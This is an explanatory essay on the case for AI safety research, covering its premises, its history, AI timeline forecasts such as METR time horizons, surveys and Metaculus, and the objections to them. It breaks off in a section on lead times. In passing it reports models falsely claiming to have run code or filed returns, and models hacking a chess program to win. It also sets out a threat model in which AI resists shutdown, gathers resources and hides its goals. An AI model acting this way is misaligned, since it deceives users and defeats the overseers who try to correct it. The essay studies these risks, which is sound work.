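# The case for AI safety from timelines, uncertainty and underfunding

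## What the argument says

AI safety research aims mainly to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause serious harm. The field is small compared with the AI industry, and its supporters make several arguments for expanding it. One of the most common has three premises: very capable AI may arrive soon, nobody has a good idea of what it will be able to do, and research on making it safe gets far less money than research on making it more powerful. Most of the main statements of this argument come from writers in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good. Critics dispute various parts of it, and people who accept all three premises still disagree about what follows from them.

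With a little more care, the argument runs like this:

1. There is a real chance that advanced AI will arrive within the next decade or two.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, so nobody can rule out that they will cause a catastrophe.
3. Safety research gets far less money, and far fewer researchers, than capability research does.

Conclusion: safety research deserves more attention and more money than it gets now.

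### The terms

*Advanced AI* here means systems that can do most of the cognitive work of skilled people. The charity evaluator GiveWell used a similar definition in its August 2015 overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Other writers refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), with different thresholds, so a probability for one of these does not apply to another.

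A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. People usually summarize it with a single year, which is often the wrong summary for this argument. Two forecasters might both give a 50% chance of arrival by 2045, while one gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 and the other gives 15%. They disagree about the chance of early arrival, which is what bears on what to do next year.

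A *catastrophe* is harm that kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. A world where everybody lives comfortably but people can no longer change its direction would count.

*Capability research* is work whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more. If an AI assistant helps people with their taxes, a team doing capability research might train it to get through a long, complicated return without losing track, while a team doing safety research might try to find out why it sometimes tells users it has filed the return when it hasn't, and stop it from doing so. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop, which it had no means of doing, according to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

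Safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more useful. Making a tax assistant more honest, for example, also makes it a better tax assistant. 80,000 Hours counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but developers use it on most leading models, and it helps make them saleable. Any estimate of how much safety research exists therefore depends on which work is counted.

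### What each premise is for

AI safety research is urgent because advanced AI may arrive soon. If advanced AI were known to be 200 years away, it might still be dangerous, but a donor could reasonably invest the money and leave the problem to people who would know what the machines looked like. Waiting is no longer reasonable if there is a real chance that advanced AI will arrive within a decade or two and the research takes years.

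The uncertainty premise explains why a modest probability of harm is enough for the argument. A catastrophe doesn't have to be likely to justify precautions, just as a fire doesn't have to be likely to justify insuring a house. The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of an event that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Ignorance matters because it leaves no grounds for treating the probability as zero. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the essayist Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of moving from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". But ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of 1% rather than one in a million, which would require some positive reason to expect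 harm.

The argument uses underfunding to explain why one more dollar or one more researcher should matter. When few people work on a problem, newcomers can still take up many of the best questions, which others would already be working on in a crowded field. Lower spending on safety than on capability research doesn't by itself show that safety is underfunded, because the two need not cost the same. Carmakers, for example, spend less on brakes than on the rest of the car, but that doesn't mean brakes are underfunded. A list of useful safety projects that can't get funding would be better evidence.

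### Three conclusions that people run together

People draw different conclusions from these premises, sometimes within a single paragraph. Some conclude only that AI safety is worth taking seriously and investigating. Others conclude that safety research deserves more money, or that AI development should slow down.

Giving AI safety some attention takes little effort, so it needs little justification. It is nearly enough that advanced AI has a real chance of arriving soon, and that there is some reason to fear a catastrophe and no way to rule one out. The premise that AI safety is underfunded hardly matters here, because a danger would still deserve attention even if governments already spent heavily on it.

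The claim that AI safety should get more money depends on the further premises that the field is underfunded and that money buys useful research. Someone who thinks safety researchers have no idea what to try next can accept that the danger is real and still decline to fund them.

Of the three conclusions, a slowdown gets the least support from the premises. Slowing AI down would delay its benefits along with its harms and would have to hold across rival companies and countries, and the premises don't account for either problem. Underfunding is a poor reason to slow down, because the obvious remedy is more money. The case for a slowdown gets stronger if the case for funding fails. If no amount of research can make advanced AI safe in the time available, the remaining options are to gain time or to stop. 80,000 Hours notes that some people think progress on the risk is virtually impossible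 without a halt to all AI development. A person can therefore accept the conclusion about a slowdown while rejecting the one about funding, so the three conclusions are not weaker and stronger versions of one view.

### Where the argument comes from

Concern about AI safety reached a wider public in 2015. *Timeline of AI safety* lists an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI among that year's events. That May, in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, Scott Alexander gave a reader who had asked for the short version of the case an argument in five steps. First, humanity will eventually build human-level AI, unless it destroys itself before then. Second, progress will then continue to AI far above the human level. Third, such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals fit ours. Fourth, people can do useful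 research on that problem now. Fifth, since they can, they probably should, because waiting for a clear and present need would be unwise.

Alexander put more than 95% on each of the claims about where AI was heading, but only about 50% on the two about research. His commenters mostly accepted the forecast too, but doubted that anyone could do anything about it yet. His list omits two of the three premises in the modern argument. He wrote "eventually" rather than "soon" in his steps, although he cited a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2040, and he included no premise about funding. He complained that Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times as much from one boxing match as the world had ever spent on AI risk, but he suspected that, after a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, the real shortage was of able people rather than money.

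A year later, Holden Karnofsky made the case for working on transformative AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he then judged the cause by three criteria: importance, neglectedness (how few resources a problem receives relative to its size) and tractability (how far added resources would reduce it). He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. He considered 20 years urgent because philanthropy often takes very long to produce results, especially when it builds a research field from almost nothing.

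Karnofsky made the case for AI safety while expecting the effects of AI to be good on the whole. He thought that government regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, partly because it would slow the development of systems that did much good and posed few risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He also saw few projects ready for a grant, and the large bet he announced was mainly a commitment of senior staff time.

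80,000 Hours turned the case into advice about careers. In its 2022 profile of the problem Benjamin Hilton guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10%, and added that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. By "existential" he meant extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. Here the gap in money, tens of millions of dollars a year for safety against billions for capabilities, is part of the summary. In July 2025 Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi replaced Hilton's profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which rests on five claims:

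1. People will probably build advanced AI systems that have long-term goals.
2. Systems with long-term goals may tend to seek power and to aim at disempowering humanity.
3. Such systems could succeed, and their success would be an existential catastrophe.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards, even though they know of the risk.
5. Work on the problem is both neglected and tractable.

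Four of the five claims concern the harm, which the three-premise version leaves almost entirely unstated. None is about timelines, which Fenwick and Qureshi use as a reason to act quickly, since they think powerful AI might arrive before 2030. They say they are very uncertain about the size of the risk and cite expert reviewers whose estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They argue that a 1% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction would still be worth taking very seriously, much as passengers on a plane with a 1% chance of crashing would want somebody working to make it safer. They also say it is hard to know whether or when a pause in building larger models would be a good idea.

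Across these texts, the recommendation stays the same while the reasons for it change. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to an effective altruist audience, Garfinkel (2018) said that if a community's interest in AI holds steady while its reasons change, its members should suspect motivated reasoning. The warning is fair, but part of the change has an innocent explanation, which is that researchers had capable systems to test by 2025 and very few in 2015. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes the 2022 profile as a mostly theoretical case and says that the new one draws on recent experiments.

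The simplest and most recent version of the argument is *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026), which the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 January 2026. He called the argument ultra-minimal and aimed it at colleagues who dismiss the subject. It starts from the claim that ASI will arrive sooner or later. He argues that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives in the next five years. Nor can anybody be confident that humanity would survive it for long. Even if progress is slower, people might gradually lose control of the world. Chappell concludes that, since nobody should neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

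Chappell holds that a 1% chance within a decade is enough. The 1% is the chance that people develop a technology they can't be confident of surviving, not the chance of extinction. If such a technology had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk for the decade would be one in a thousand. The 1% in the 80,000 Hours profile is the probability of the disaster itself, while Karnofsky's 1% and 10% are probabilities that transformative AI arrives, harmful or not. Writers who quote "even a 1% chance" without saying what it is a chance of can therefore mean risks that differ by a factor of ten or more.

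Chappell's formal conclusion includes precautions, but in a footnote he leaves their form open and says he is addressing only people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all. In the replies, a commenter with the username fergusq put the chance of ASI in any given decade far below 1%, but argued that the case for safety work would fail even at 1%. The commenter wrote that the risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist. Chappell defended his probability but said he did not know enough to comment on the usefulness of safety research.

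### The two unstated premises

The three-premise version of the argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion: that advanced AI could do great harm, and that research can reduce the harm. Without them, the argument would apply equally to a new kind of board game that might arrive soon, in a form nobody can predict, with almost no funding for research on its safety.

The usual reasons for expecting harm begin with how developers make AI systems. They train a system on vast amounts of data, then reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, rather than programming its goals directly, so it does not always turn out as they intended. 80,000 Hours cites models that researchers told to win at chess, which hacked the game program to make it declare checkmate. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goal and gather resources. One with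 the wrong goal could therefore come into conflict with people, and if it understood its own situation, it might hide that goal until nobody could stop it. Competition between companies and between countries tempts developers to release systems before they are sure of them. Karnofsky adds misuse, in which tyrants or terrorists operate a system that does what they wish. Critics contest much of this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect future AI to consist of useful tools under human control, and Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training does not reward a system for secret plots.

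The argument also assumes that research helps, and Garfinkel explained why this doesn't follow from the size of the stakes. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the whole industrial revolution, and wanted it to go well for people living today, would have had very little idea what to do. Garfinkel still described himself as fairly optimistic about safety work, because it offered at least some plausible ways to affect the long-run future and most other causes offered fewer.

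## How soon advanced AI might arrive

The first premise is that advanced AI has a real chance of arriving within a decade or two. There are no past cases to check this against, so forecasters use indirect evidence. Some extrapolate trends in AI capabilities. Others survey experts, or model how fast AI research would go once AI systems did much of it themselves.

Extending a trend works only if the trend continues and tracks the thing one wants to predict. Surveys of AI researchers are useful only if those researchers can forecast decades ahead, which takes a different skill from building language models, and nobody has yet had a chance to show that skill on this question. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus rely on practice rather than expertise. Anyone can enter a forecast, and the site scores forecasts for accuracy. The combined forecasts have done well on short-term, well-defined questions,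 but that success may not carry over to an unprecedented event many years away.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, working for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a human brain performs and when developers could afford to train a system on a comparable scale. Her median was about 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over part of AI research, progress speeds up, and the next systems take over more. Models like these are useful because their builders have to write down their assumptions, but the assumptions are shaky. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in them can move the answer by decades. The output of Davidson's model depends mostly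 on how much research AI can take over and how quickly, which is equally uncertain.

### What the date is a date of

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116, which is 69 years later even though the two milestones sound almost the same.

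Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The RAND report defines HLMI inconsistently. Its summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, while a later chapter describes systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The second definition is much easier to meet and closer to what "advanced AI" means here.

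Other forecasters define advanced AI differently. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, asks about AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus has to be able to settle its questions, so it defines AGI as a list of criteria that someone can check. Such a list is usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the site's dates earlier than those in surveys.

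It also matters whether a forecast is for the first system in a laboratory, wide use, or visible effects on the economy. American factories' productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The date of the first system matters most for AI safety, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it.

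### Trends in what AI systems can do

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The researchers start with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They hire professionals with about five years' experience to do most of these tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each. Then they run the model six times on every task, check the runs for cheating, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

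P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human needs, and a and b are numbers METR fits for each model. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, where log₂ t = a/b. The 80% horizon is always shorter, with log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b. A small b means the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are far apart.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance on each task varies. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

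Most of the 50% horizons below are rounded values from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours (2 hours 17 minutes in METR's own account) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
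| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026, when METR added it | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are imprecise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

The estimated growth rate of AI's time horizon depends on the starting date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and still close to seven months over the whole series. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the 89 days are best read as about three months.

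The assumed doubling time shifts the forecast by more than a year. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. Models will reach month-long software tasks around January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or in the spring of 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

Errors in the human timings have a limited effect on forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks whose duration was only guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date of any milestone by only four to eight months.

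A different problem, according to the statistician William Fithian, is that multiplying the length of a task by the same amount does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. His re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models made the easier jump between early 2023 and late 2024, and the harder one in about a year after that. If Fithian is right, the recent speed-up is larger than METR's chart suggests.

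The faster growth in time horizons may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, attributes it to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, that source of growth runs out, and the post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its median forecast for AGI is still only three years away.

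METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon gives a date for AI that can do most skilled work.

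Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports progress of 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's measure, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version of the index. By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling roughly every four months, which lies between METR's two figures. This agreement only mildly supports either measure, because the rule comes from models METR had already tested.

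METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

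### AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, anyone who modelled the automation of AI research had to guess how much AI was helping. In late 2026 METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's overall best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up comes from its own AI. The true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

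Outsiders can't check these numbers properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further limits that METR acknowledges: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks much of the jump was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the jump.

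Even if the doubling is real, the arrival date is still very uncertain. Suppose advanced AI was ten years away at the old pace. The wait would now be five years if research stays twice as fast, a little over two if the pace keeps doubling every year, and nine if the speed-up disappears after one year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

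### The forecasts side by side

Two of the forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the AI Futures Project. FRI runs a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It surveyed the experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

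| Who | What would have to exist | Date | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers in 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | The 2022 survey gave 2060 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | The survey predates most of the models above |
| FRI expert panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | Assumes arrival before 2100 |
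| Metaculus | A general AI system by the site's own criteria | about 2033 in early 2026, October 2032 by July | The bar is lower than most definitions |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI that does software tasks of more than a year | end of 2027 | A fast scenario, since revised |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |

The FRI date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% later. The panel's definition of AGI is also very demanding. A system that beats good professionals at 19 jobs out of 20 would not meet it, but would easily count as advanced AI in the sense used here.

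OpenAI's target is a goal rather than a forecast. It is also much narrower than the other milestones, since an automated researcher might run experiments very well but be unable to manage a hospital. Reaching it would probably bring the other dates closer, because an automated researcher could speed up AI research.

### Reasons to think the dates are too early

The oldest objection is that people have always expected human-level AI fairly soon. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied past predictions and found that forecasters tend to put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they make the prediction. A date in that range makes the subject feel urgent but is far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The dataset was small, as Sarma and colleagues note, and Metaculus doesn't fit the pattern, since its median went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in 2026. The surveys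 of experts do fit it, since AI Impacts' date was 24 years away in 2023 and about 18 years away at the end of 2024, and the FRI experts' date is 24 years away. The objection is therefore a good reason to put less weight on surveys, but not to expect a later date, because people who habitually answer "in 20 years" will sometimes guess too late as well as too early.

A second objection is that benchmarks exaggerate how much useful work AI can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the study's premise flawed. He argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is an odd measure of difficulty and that a 50% success rate is an odd standard. METR can answer part of this, because its 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as the 50% ones, from a lower level. But many jobs need a success rate closer to 99%, which METR can't measure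 well because it would need far more tasks and very short ones.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every one of them, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also objects that METR's sample of human testers is small and biased. An experiment by METR shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

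Naam's version of the objection is the most damaging because he has data on real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' researchers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's 16-minute figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

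A fixed 33-fold gap would delay timelines by only about five doublings, which is 20 months if each doubling takes four months, or almost three years if each takes seven. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam himself says that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

Slow growth would be a much bigger problem for short timelines, but whether growth has been slow depends on the success rate one picks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about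 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points a month, and the 80% values lie far outside the data, though the October one is close to Naam's.

OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. This fits the breakdown by type of work, in which agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. The 80% figure is probably the better guide to when AI can replace a researcher, and it supports Naam. The 50% figure may be more useful for estimating when AI can do a lot of a researcher's work under supervision. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder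 work, the figures understate the improvement.

A third objection is that language models are the wrong path. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that a system trained to predict the next piece of text has no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no real capacity to plan, so making it bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He proposes a design that would instead learn abstract representations of the world from observation. Supporters of scaling reply that performance has improved predictably as computation has grown by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why this should stop. They also expect synthetic data to help when developers run out of good human text, which will happen between 2026 and 2032 according to one estimate.

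Even if LeCun is right about language models, advanced AI might not be far off. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. Researchers already use language models to run experiments, and could also use them to help find a design that replaces language models. Some sceptics doubt this because they think a new design needs conceptual leaps that current systems can't make. METR found that its staff had no use for any AI-designed evaluation, which is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. People who hold this view tend to expect AGI in the 2050s or later.

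The last objection is that the heads of AI companies, who give some of the earliest dates, need investors to believe them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, and his company went public later that year. Big technology firms have put hundreds of billions of dollars a year behind such expectations. This spending doesn't prove that they are sincere, because a firm may spend that much only because it is afraid of falling behind. Nor does it independently confirm the dates, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the biggest spenders are often the ones with the boldest forecasts.

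The suspicion is reasonable, but a wish to sell shares doesn't easily explain why Amodei has also called on all the leading companies to slow down. Even if we ignore what company leaders say, the surveys and Metaculus still give dates from the early 2030s to about 2050.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Several careful forecasters have recently expected AI progress to come later than it did, the opposite of the error we would expect if hype had misled them. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her software forecasts much too conservative, although she didn't take the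 12-hour estimate literally.

Another case concerns what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which they normally do on hard problems. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon under this restriction could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they roughly estimate 15 to 40 minutes for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

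These examples shouldn't count for too much, because people who find that they were wrong in an interesting direction are more likely to write about it, and because two of the three cases concern benchmarks, where progress is fastest. Other forecasts have been too early. In the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that this was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100 for real research tasks at OpenAI. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress on test scores and overestimated progress on dependable work, so their record gives little reason to move all the dates in either direction.

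### Earlier dates and lasting disagreement

Sarma and colleagues at RAND published their review in April 2026. Large language models wrote most of the first draft under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked the facts and citations. They conclude that forecasts have moved earlier regardless of method. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Cotra's model gives a central date around 2030 with updated inputs. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of the shift robust, but the dates very sensitive to definitions and methods.

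They also argue that the signal is stronger because independent methods agree. That seems too generous, because survey respondents, Metaculus volunteers and model builders all use the same new systems and look at the same METR chart, so one misleading benchmark could push all of their dates in the same direction. The review also mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, though it acknowledges that a technical plateau, tight credit or a public backlash could bring another "AI winter".

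The disagreement persists despite all this new evidence. Different definitions explain some of it, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data still reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three questions: whether bigger versions of current systems will be enough, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after it reaches the human level. The first question matters most for the date of arrival, and ordinary benchmark gains won't settle it because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike anything in their training. In the meantime, they advise governments to prepare for several possible dates instead of picking one.

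Still, nearly all the sources support at least a one-in-ten chance that AI able to do most skilled cognitive work will exist by the mid-2040s. The FRI experts give about a 40% chance by 2050, on a stricter definition than the one used here. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys reach even odds in the 2040s, and Metaculus does so in the early 2030s. LeCun, who thinks the industry is on the wrong path, wrote of several years or a decade. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky also gave at least a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Arrival before 2030 is a much stronger claim, and the evidence for it comes mainly from software benchmarks and from companies that are trying to make it happen.

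## Whether safety research must start before the date is known

A funder who knew that advanced AI would arrive in 2040 still wouldn't know when to start paying for safety research. That depends on the *lead time*, which is how long the research needs before anyone can use its results. Research that needs two years could start as late as 2037, but research that needs thirty would have had to start by 2010.

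Estimates of the lead time are rare and rough. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which tries to make an AI's goals fit ours, lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the work would take about 50 years. McAleese accepted a possible error of a factor of ten because he was comparing AI with other dangers that differ in size by at least that much. An error that large matters more for choosing a starting date, because a problem that takes five years needs a very different plan from one that takes 500.

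It is probably more useful to ask this about single projects. A developer might add a monitor to an existing model within months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. A new field can take longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

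### Visitors in thirty to fifty years

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that a superior alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. In the retelling in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Russell himself gave a timeline of about eighty years and called it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, as quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson. He and Dafoe had also objected when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed the danger by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. They replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence never assumed it was imminent, according to *Beyond Near- and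 Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020).

Russell's comparison assumes that the aliens are certainly coming and have told us roughly when. AI has no such date, and people are building it themselves, so they can study early versions and could decide to stop. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger can be ignored because it is decades away, but it is less helpful to someone who takes the warning seriously, thinks hard about it and can't find anything useful to do yet.

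Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who say it is too early to prepare should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start. If they can't, he suspects they are procrastinating.

### Waiting for a sign

One such schedule would be to start safety research only when there is a clear sign that AGI is near. Yudkowsky spends most of his essay arguing that no such sign will come.

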